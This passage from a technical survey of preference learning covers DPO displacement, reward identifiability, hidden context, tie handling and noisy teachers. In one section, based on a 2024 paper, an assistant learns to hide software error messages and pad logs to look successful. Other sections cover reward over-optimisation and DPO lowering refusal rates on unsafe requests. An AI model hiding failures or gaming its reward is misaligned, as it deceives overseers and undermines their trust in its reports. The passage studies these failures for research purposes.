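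Which answers gained probability in place of the preferred one depended on the pair. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but this did little harm because variants such as "yes" took its place. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely, even though the teacher had chosen between two negative answers.

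Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model represents words. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, and scores the word by how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. When the words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors have in common.

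A made-up example shows the effect. Each word has two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 2) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), so training moves the state away from both disagreement and emphasis. A small step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −3 units, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But if "Never" and "Yes" were equally likely at the start, the step makes "No" less likely overall and "Yes" more likely.

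For longer answers, the researchers devised a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors. They sum the vectors along each answer, take the inner product of the two totals, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's total. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses, so a pair of answers that look different can still cause them.

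The most worrying result is that training models to prefer refusals can make them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then used DPO to teach it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on requests held back from training. Since the training had no other goal, the drop cannot be a side effect of making the models more helpful.

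This gives developers another reason to be careful with pairs of nearly equal options. A reward model usually learns little from the teacher's choice between them, but a policy trained directly on that choice can become more likely to produce a third option, even if the teacher chose correctly. Being similar to the model is not the same as being similar to a person, though, because a person may easily tell apart two responses with similar internal vectors.

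### Repairs and objections

Razin and colleagues addressed displacement by discarding the pairs most likely to cause it. Keeping only the 5% with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall in refusals, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Adding a loss term that trains the student to reproduce preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

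Filtering discards most of the teacher's work, and not everyone agrees it is necessary. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, uses a curriculum, a planned order of training examples. With Llama-3-8B and a general collection of chat preferences, MixDPO outperformed two methods that add a term for preferred answers to the DPO loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps close pairs, but uses them only as evidence about which behaviour is better and does not apply a DPO-style loss to push the two answers apart. These results do not refute the refusal experiment, where most pairs offered a choice between two refusals. General chat data is more varied, so discarding its close pairs may do more harm than good.

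Other repairs change the loss so that result 2 in the table no longer scores as well as result 1. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers changes. In its simplest form, the penalty is a chosen weight times the square of log(new total / old total). It is zero for result 1, which keeps the total at 0.60, and 0.77 times the weight for result 2, which lowers the total to 0.25. For real answers, which can run to hundreds of words, the method uses probabilities adjusted for length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper reports a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval2, a test of answer quality, and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

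*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of how far the policy has moved. It proves that a measure must meet a certain condition to resist displacement, but not that meeting the condition is enough. The resulting method reduced displacement in experiments that mostly used one model and one dataset.

Im and colleagues also help explain why DPO often improves answers despite making the preferred ones less likely. They found that DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens (words or pieces of words) by between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop within an answer was typically around 10. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one such drop makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities hardly change. The student may still write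 a very similar answer with a different word in that place. Razin and colleagues likewise accept that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

Preferred answers do not have to become less likely during training, although a stronger objection is that they must. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the average change in log-probability equals a KL divergence with its sign reversed, which can never be positive. This is true for answers sampled from the reference policy, because any change to a policy makes its old answers less likely on average, but preferred answers are not a random sample. In result 1, the average log-probability of the reference policy's answers falls, while the preferred answer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.48. The argument is more convincing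 when engineers first train the reference policy on the preferred answers, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest when the original reference model is unavailable.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that when both answers in a comparison lose probability, it moves to answers outside the training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of it goes to the answer the model already gave the highest probability. That answer may be good, but DPO does not ensure this. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO has no mechanism for making a good answer more likely if the comparisons do not include it. A separate reward model can score new answers during training, although its scores may be wrong. The same problem arises for robots that choose from a continuous range of actions, since lowering the probability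 of one movement does not specify which movement should replace it.

### What developers use

Both routes remain in use for language models. Aouad and colleagues write that training after the initial stage typically involves learning a reward from preferences, either explicitly or implicitly as in DPO. Im and colleagues, working at Apple, call direct methods a common way to align language models, but the models they cite as successes date from 2024. Neither statement shows how much the largest laboratories rely on each route in 2026.

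The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, gives a more specific account. The model's developers used DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that penalizes making a preferred answer less likely than it was under the reference policy. They also used a reward model to select pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed by a suitable amount. The report links displacement to pairs in which few edits would turn one answer into the other, but edit distance did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

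## What comparisons leave undetermined

Developers can fit a reward model to comparisons or train a policy on them directly, but neither method can recover information that the comparisons do not contain. Collecting more answers reduces random error, but it does not help when two reward functions predict the same answers to every question, or when developers have misunderstood what the teacher was judging.

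### After unlimited answers

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions would still be possible if a teacher compared every pair of behaviours infinitely many times, judging each by its total reward. The result depends on whether she never errs or errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known β. It also depends on whether she compares segments of any length or only complete trajectories.

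| The teacher compares | Still open if she errs as predicted | Still open if she never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Rewards for steps that can never happen | The same, plus the scale of the rewards and, in some tasks, their relative sizes |
| Complete trajectories | Rewards for steps the student can never reach, and bonuses that cancel out by the end | The same, plus the scale and possibly more |

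Suppose a reward function gives the cup-carrying robot three extra points for entering a corridor and takes three away for leaving it. Every delivery that starts and ends outside the corridor keeps the same total reward, so no comparison of complete deliveries can reveal the bonus. A segment that stops in the corridor would reveal it. Researchers call this kind of reward change potential shaping.

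The table also shows that a teacher who errs predictably is more informative than a perfect one. As in the earlier example of 100 comparisons between two routes, her error rate reveals how much better one option is, while perfect answers reveal only which one is better. If she picks B over A 60% of the time, the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

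This works only if the errors follow the formula, which accidental button presses do not. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

### When the order is not enough

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses a gamble to prove that even perfect comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. The student can take a safe action worth 0 points or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10 points. The risky action is better on average if a win is worth 11 points, but worse if a win is worth 9. In both cases, a perfect teacher who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss third, so her answers cannot show which action the student should take.

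A teacher who sometimes errs would eventually reveal whether winning is worth 11 or 9. With β = 1, she would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Both errors are too rare to measure in practice. With β = 0.1, she would pick the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and an engineer could distinguish the two cases with about a thousand answers. The less reliable teacher is more useful here because she errs often enough for the engineer to measure her error rate.

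Short segments can cause the same problem even when nothing depends on chance. Suppose the robot can take a one-step shortcut that loses 10 points or a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps loses 4 points, but the shortcut is better if each loses 6. A perfect teacher who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the shortcut in both cases. Comparing the whole routes would show which is better. In general, when the outcome of every action is certain, a perfect ranking of complete trajectories is enough, because the top-ranked trajectory is the best course.

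### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

A student does not need to know the exact reward function if every remaining candidate has the same best policies. Doubling every reward or adding bonuses that cancel out, for example, does not change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues found that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless in this sense, as long as the student acts in the environment where it learned. Perfect comparisons are an exception because of cases like the gamble.

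Such differences can still matter in practice. When training also penalizes moving away from a reference policy, doubling the reward halves the weight of that penalty relative to the reward. Intermediate bonuses can make a good policy easier or harder to find by trial and error. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, use this point to argue that an accurate reward model may still be a poor one to train on.

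Moving to a new environment can also make harmless ambiguity harmful. If a robot learned in a house without stairs, no comparison has constrained the reward for falling down stairs. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for demonstrations by a teacher who plans for the best outcome on average. Such demonstrations reveal a step's reward only as an average over what might happen next, and a new environment can change how likely each outcome is. Segment comparisons avoid this particular problem because the teacher sees which outcome occurred.

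One harmful ambiguity comes from the common practice of comparing clips of equal length. Adding the same number to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted answers stay the same. But in many tasks the student can decide when to finish, and the added number can then change which behavior is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. If the learned reward is two points higher at every step, the robot gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

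This does not contradict the first row of the table, because Skalse and colleagues allow the teacher to compare segments of different lengths, including segments with no steps. Engineers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. In the grid-world tasks of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, rewards learned from segment totals performed extremely badly without a special correction for this problem.

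Comparisons of single steps also don't show how much the teacher values later rewards relative to immediate ones. This matters for language models because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step, so a preference between two answers doesn't indicate whether the teacher would accept a less helpful answer now for a better conversation later.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

All these results assume that the teacher compares the total reward collected in each segment, or partial return. The alternative, which *Contrastive Preference Learning* also uses, is that she judges a segment by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested which assumption fits people better. Where actions have certain outcomes, the two quantities are:

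partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and V(s) is the total reward the student could still collect from situation s by acting perfectly. The Bradley–Terry model uses either return₁ − return₂ or regret₂ − regret₁ as the difference in score.

The study illustrates the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but by the end cannot avoid a crash. In the second, it starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −50. The first clip has a partial return of 0, because the crash has not happened yet, and the second has a partial return of −1, so a teacher who compares partial returns prefers the first. The regret of the first is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 and that of the second is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, so a teacher who compares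 regrets prefers the second.

When outcomes depend on chance, regret becomes the sum of V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps, where Q is the average total reward from taking action aₜ and then acting perfectly. This removes luck from the judgement. For example, someone who compares partial returns prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to buying none, while someone who compares regrets prefers not buying it, even though it won.

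Regret has a theoretical advantage because its minimum is zero and only the best actions achieve it. A complete ranking by regret therefore identifies every best action, and so the best policies, even if the teacher never errs. The ranking also changes if adding a constant to every reward changes which actions are best. But ranking by regret is harder for the teacher, who has to recognise good decisions before seeing how they turn out.

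To test the two assumptions, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to guide a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost one or two points depending on the road, coins added one point, and roadblocks subtracted one. The instructions presented the points as dollars. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

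The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. The gain is modest, although no model could reach a loss of zero because people could also call two paths equal. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the path that left the van better placed (a correlation of at least 0.3), which is more direct evidence that they considered more than the points collected.

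The choice of model also affected what the student learned. Calculating regret normally requires finding the best policy under each candidate reward function, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers instead prepared a set of policies in advance, recorded what each would go on to collect, and used the most rewarding of them to approximate the best policy. Both models always led to nearly optimal behaviour with about 180 or more human answers, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 18 to 90.

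If anything, the comparison favored partial return. The researchers collected a second batch of pairs to help that model, because without them it had performed worse than a student moving at random. But the participants had just learned the rules of a small game in which the good decisions were fairly easy to see. People judging an unfamiliar robot may not know which actions are best and may have to rely on what they see happen.

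### Changing the teacher to fit the model

An engineer can encourage people to answer the way the formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same kind of delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people each path's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group.

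The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They also tested a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, where they tried to steer some people towards judging the change in expected return, which includes luck as well as how well placed the van is at the end. They asked this group "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

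| Method | Intended standard | People (method/control) | Did answers fit it better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Showing the figure | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
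| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No clear change | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
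| Changing the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Showing people the figure worked for both regret and partial return, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what engineers are trying to learn. Training is more practical, though calculating regret and then learning a second game seems to have tired people. Even untrained people's answers in the second game fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return, which left less room for training in regret to make a difference.

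Training people to use partial return led to a worse result, which shows that a closer fit between people's preferences and the formula is not always an improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to the identifiability problems of partial return. Plausibly, people who followed the formula closely stopped providing useful information about where each path led.

These results should be read with caution because, apart from the first experiment, each condition had only nine or ten people. The tests also compared individual answers, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other, so the p-values overstate how confident we can be that the effects would appear in other people. The researchers judged the improvements in learned reward from performance curves rather than with a statistical test. In the tunnel game, asking people which path they would prefer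 to start with moved their answers significantly towards regret, which was not the aim.

Everyone in these experiments had the same assigned goal, so a change in their answers could not reflect a change in that goal. With a real household robot, "better decision-making" might lead a person to overlook the spills she minds most. Her answers would then be more consistent but reflect a goal slightly different from her own.

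### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of teachers prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B. The fitted difference in reward is 0.41, the same as for a single teacher who picks A 60% of the time because she is nearly indifferent. Yet everyone in the divided group may have a strong preference. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two cases, since the indifferent teacher would often change her answer and the committed ones would not. But developers often train the reward model on pooled answers, with no information about who gave them.

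Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a teacher's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as her identity, her instructions or the day of the week. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a term from voting theory for the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the reward model can give each option any score.

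The count can give surprising results with more than two options. Suppose 60% of teachers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share won against the other two | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

If the data included only A and B, the reward model would score A 0.41 higher than B. Once the data include C, it scores B about 0.31 higher than A, even though 60% of teachers still prefer A to B and none ranks C first. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developer happens to include.

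It also gives teachers a reason to answer dishonestly. If the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would win. Voting theorists have long known this weakness of Borda counts. This matters in practice if teachers know how a developer will use their answers and care about the outcome.

Comparisons record which option each person prefers but not how strongly, so the option most people prefer can be worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 20% of users who are low-income would gain 10 points from the information and the other 80% would lose 1 point. Including it would gain users 1.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons would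 favour leaving it out. If the low-income students would gain only 2 points, leaving it out would be better on average, but everyone would give the same answers.

For this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that pooling is safe when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option, because the ranking by Borda count then normally matches the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting this condition, but a lasting difference in income does not.

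Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version learns an average and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of several score levels. If the range is wide, teachers may have used different standards, and more data will not necessarily narrow the range.

They tested the idea on chatbot comparisons in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method detected the mixture without any labels for which standard applied.

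The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model of score ranges reduced this to 13.4% when it ranked answers by a score near the bottom of their range. It judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These figures describe only the reward models' choices, because the experiment did not train a chatbot on them. Ranking by the worst plausible score protects against answers that some people find terrible, but it does not give extra weight to an answer, like the grant information, that would greatly benefit a minority.

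A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can learn several rewards instead of one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* groups people by alternating between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting each model, mainly to the labels of the people assigned to it. Everyone else's labels keep a small weight so that a model with few people does not overfit. In this method people label single segments as good or bad, but the same grouping could apply to comparisons.

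In simulated walking and running, this improved all three of the paper's measures of overall welfare compared with a single shared policy. It also did better than learning separately from each person's few labels. The developer chooses the number of groups. With only a few groups, each policy is easier to check for safety, which matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons, but someone with unusual preferences may still end up in a group whose policy suits her badly.

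Even when each person has an accurate reward model, some people may get worse policies than others because some reward models are harder to train on. Kim and Choi address this by using a policy trained for one person as the starting point for another. Their system keeps every policy it produces and gives each person the one that her reward model scores highest. In tests with 12 scripted users who made no errors, average satisfaction was 0.514 in one task, compared with 0.388 for the best alternative, and 0.328 compared with 0.175 in another. Satisfaction was calculated from the scripts' own formulas, so the tests do not show whether people would notice the difference.

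### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Hidden context is information that the teacher has and the reward model lacks. The teacher can also be the one missing information, since a software assistant may do most of its work where its user cannot see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a student learns when the teacher sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest.

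The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages by having the computer discard them. The numbers here are invented. When the teacher sees an empty log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error.

| What happened | What the teacher sees | True reward | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
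| Success, short log | Empty log | 10 | 6.8 |
| Success, long log | Clear evidence of success | 9 | 9 |
| Failure, error shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, error hidden | Empty log | −6 | 6.8 |

The teacher's estimate for an empty log is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8. A reward model that treats her answers as correct learns the values in the last column. The student therefore learns two behaviors, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. After a failure, it hides the error, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. After a success, it fills the log with unnecessary detail, which they call overjustification. This loses a point but removes the teacher's doubt.

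Lang and colleagues proved that if a given situation looks the same to the teacher every time, any policy that is best by her estimates but not in reality must do at least one of these two things. They assume that the teacher is otherwise ideal, with clear goals and errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. More comparisons would only make the student better at producing what looks good to her.

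An engineer who knows what the teacher believes when she sees an empty log can sometimes correct for that belief. If other answers have established that a quiet success is worth 10, a hidden failure must be worth (6.8 − 0.8 × 10) / 0.2 = −6, and the student learns not to hide errors. Without those other answers, a success could instead be worth 8 and a hidden failure 2, which would also average 6.8, and hiding the error would then be the right choice. Lang and colleagues show that this remaining ambiguity disappears in some tasks but allows arbitrarily bad policies in others.

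Their small experiments found that modelling the teacher's view can improve the student's behaviour, but the method depends on knowing her beliefs. If the engineer thought the teacher gave success a 70% chance instead of 80%, the same calculation would give a hidden failure a value of about −0.7. That is better than the value of an error shown openly, so the student would go back to hiding errors. Showing the teacher more of what happened removes the need to guess her beliefs, but she may not have time to read thousands of lines of logs.

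### How optimisation exploits the gaps

The student searches for whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward, including behaviour that no teacher has compared, so reward functions that fit the same comparisons can lead it to different choices. Suppose a perfect teacher has said only that route B is better than route A for the cup-carrying robot. Her answer is consistent with counting each spill as either 8 or 20 extra minutes. The robot then finds route D, which takes one minute and spills 0.2 times on average. At 8 minutes per spill, D comes to 2.6 minutes and B to 4, so the robot should switch to D. At 20, D comes to 5 and B is still better.

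A wider search makes such disagreements more likely to matter. The behaviour with the highest score may be very good, or the learned reward may overrate it, and a student that considers more possibilities is more likely to find one that is greatly overrated. Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation as the stage at which increasing the learned reward reduces the true reward. This is easy to see in best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose a model can write four answers with learned rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and true values of 0, 2, 4 and 1.

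| Answers written (n) | Average learned reward of the one kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The learned reward rises throughout, but the true value peaks at two answers. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then declined. Later work showed a similar rise and fall for methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO.

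*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between learned and gold reward for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, it uses 256 answers to each prompt to calculate the average gold reward for every smaller n, as in the table above. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 when n is 256. This lets the researchers compare reward models under the same amount of selection. During reinforcement learning, they check 10% of the training answers against the gold model and impose a penalty, and they report that frequent checks reduce the gap. Developers with only human teachers have no gold model, so each check would take a person's time.

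Robots face the same risk even without further training. Some choose each movement by simulating many possible action sequences and scoring them with a reward learned from preferences. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies how this search exploits errors in the reward, and proposes a test, calculated from the planner's own samples, to limit how selectively the planner searches. It also lists averaging several reward models among the methods that reduced over-optimisation in earlier work. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes, as they might about a route that no teacher has judged. If they all learned from a teacher who took an empty log as a sign of success, they would probably all give the hidden failure a high score.

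## Ties, skipped questions and unclear comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for the answer "I can't tell". Some interfaces let the teacher give that answer anyway, while others make her guess. Either way, an engineer has to decide how the student should treat a comparison with no clear winner.

### Discarding a tie or counting it as half

The simplest course is to discard the pair. Li and colleagues do so in their study of feature-dependent noise, because they think a tied pair gives the reward model no help in telling good behaviour from bad. The usual alternative is a label of 0.5, or half an answer for each segment. If P is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, the loss for a tied pair is:

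−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

This loss is lowest at P = 0.5, so training moves the two scores closer together. A tie is evidence that the difference is small, so a student that discards the pair loses that evidence.

The choice made little difference in an experiment by Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, by having a scripted teacher pick the more accurate of two predictions or declare a tie if both were equally accurate. In the puzzle game Sokoban, counting ties as half lowered the final error from 0.115 to 0.086 when the questions were random, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 when the questions targeted the model's weak spots. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. However, these were exact ties on a small game board, and a person who says "about equal" usually means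 there is a small difference.

### A model with room for ties

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, treat "about equal" as a third answer with its own probability. They add one number, δ, the smallest difference in reward that the teacher can perceive. With β = 1:

P(picks 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − (R₁ − R₂))]

P(picks 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + (R₁ − R₂))]

P(about equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(picks 1) × P(picks 2)

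The three probabilities add up to one. When δ is zero, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the teacher picks an option more than half the time only if its reward is higher than the other's by more than δ. The table compares the two models for δ = 1.

| Difference in reward | Forced choice: better / worse | With a tie option: better / worse / about equal |
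|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.20 / 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.05 / 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.01 / 0.04 |

The second row applies to the cup-carrying robot if the teacher would accept eight minutes of delay to avoid a spill (w = 8), which makes route B better than route A by 0.4. The tie option cuts her wrong answers from 40% to 20%, but she also gives fewer right ones.

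Suppose she answers this question many times and the student fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the student discards the ties, 64% of the remaining answers favour B, which implies a difference of 0.58. If it counts each tie as half a win for each route, the implied difference is 0.32. Both methods rank the routes correctly, but the first estimates w at about 8.6 and the second at about 7.7. Only a student that models the ties gets the true value of 8. Rescaling all the rewards would not remove the error, because it is not proportional to the true difference (a difference of 4 is estimated as 4.96 by the first method and 3.58 by the second).

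Bıyık and colleagues tested their model with simulated users in four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. Offering "about equal" consistently reduced wrong answers and helped the student learn faster. To test whether the ties themselves were useful, the researchers also offered the option but discarded those answers. Discarding them slowed learning in three of the four tasks and had very little effect in the fourth. In another test, each user had a different δ between 0 and 2, and the student had to estimate it along with the reward. Learning was harder than when the student knew δ in advance, but it still went better than when users were made to choose.

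The simulated users' answers followed the formula exactly, which favours a student built on the same formula. Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study with people, but they always asked participants to choose between the two options, so the study doesn't show how people use a tie button.

People may also report a tie for different reasons. Someone comparing a fast, messy delivery with a slow, tidy one may be unable to choose because she hasn't decided how much tidiness matters. The formula would treat her answer as a sign that the two rewards are close, though one could be much higher once she decides. Separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare", like those Christiano and colleagues offered, avoid this problem.

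### Scripted teachers with one fault each

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses scripted teachers to test which kinds of imperfect answer harm learning most. One teacher is perfect and always picks the segment with the higher total reward, while each of the others has a single fault.

| Teacher | Fault |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
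| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Indifferent | Calls the segments equal if their totals are close, giving a label of 0.5 |

For the short-sighted teacher, a step ten places before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as the last step. This weighting imitates a person who mainly remembers how the clip finished.

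Lee and colleagues trained students with two existing algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Students often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers, which sometimes pick the worse segment. They did fairly well with the skipping and indifferent teachers. On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, in which a four-legged robot walks, these two teachers were even more useful than the perfect one.

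A likely reason is that the perfect teacher picks a winner even when two segments differ by a thousandth of a point. The loss treats that answer like any other and keeps pushing the two scores apart, whereas a label of 0.5 keeps them close. The advantage of the skipping teacher is harder to explain. In their results, Lee and colleagues say this teacher skips similar behaviours, but by their own definition it skips pairs where both segments are poor, whether or not they are alike.

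Questions that ended in ties could still be useful. With the indifferent teacher on Quadruped, questions about which the reward model was uncertain produced more ties than random questions, yet led to higher returns. Label smoothing, a common remedy for unreliable labels that moves every label slightly towards 0.5, did not help with wrong answers. A tie is useful because it marks a particular pair as close, whereas smoothing treats all pairs alike.

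### Errors that follow similarity

The mistaken teacher in B-Pref is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a difficult one. Li and colleagues instead made errors depend on the pair. In one version, the chance of a wrong label is 1 divided by the squared distance between the two trajectories, up to a maximum of 1, so errors are more common when the trajectories are similar. In another, which they call margin-dependent noise, they take the pairs whose two trajectories get the closest scores from the student's reward model and reverse all of those labels.

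RIME is a method for finding wrong labels by checking which ones contradict the reward model's predictions. The table shows the average final returns of three simulated robots when 30% of labels were wrong.

| Robot | Errors at random | Errors on similar trajectories | Errors on pairs with close predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 |

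Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the standard deviations range from about 80 to 230, so most of these differences are uncertain. The fall from 473 to 182 is the clearest. At an error rate of 40%, HalfCheetah scored 309 with random errors and 2 with margin-dependent ones.

Errors on close pairs are hard to filter out because a wrong label's loss is not much higher than a right one's. If the reward model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, a wrong label has a loss of 3.0 and a right one 0.05. If the probability is 0.55, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60. In most of Li and colleagues' comparisons, RIME, which tries to find errors, was not consistently better than methods that don't.

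Margin-dependent noise produces more wrong labels than a teacher's real uncertainty would, though. A person who cannot tell two clips apart will guess right about half the time, but this procedure makes every selected label wrong. It also selects pairs that the reward model scores similarly. Early in training, these may include a robot that walks and one that falls over, which no attentive person would confuse.

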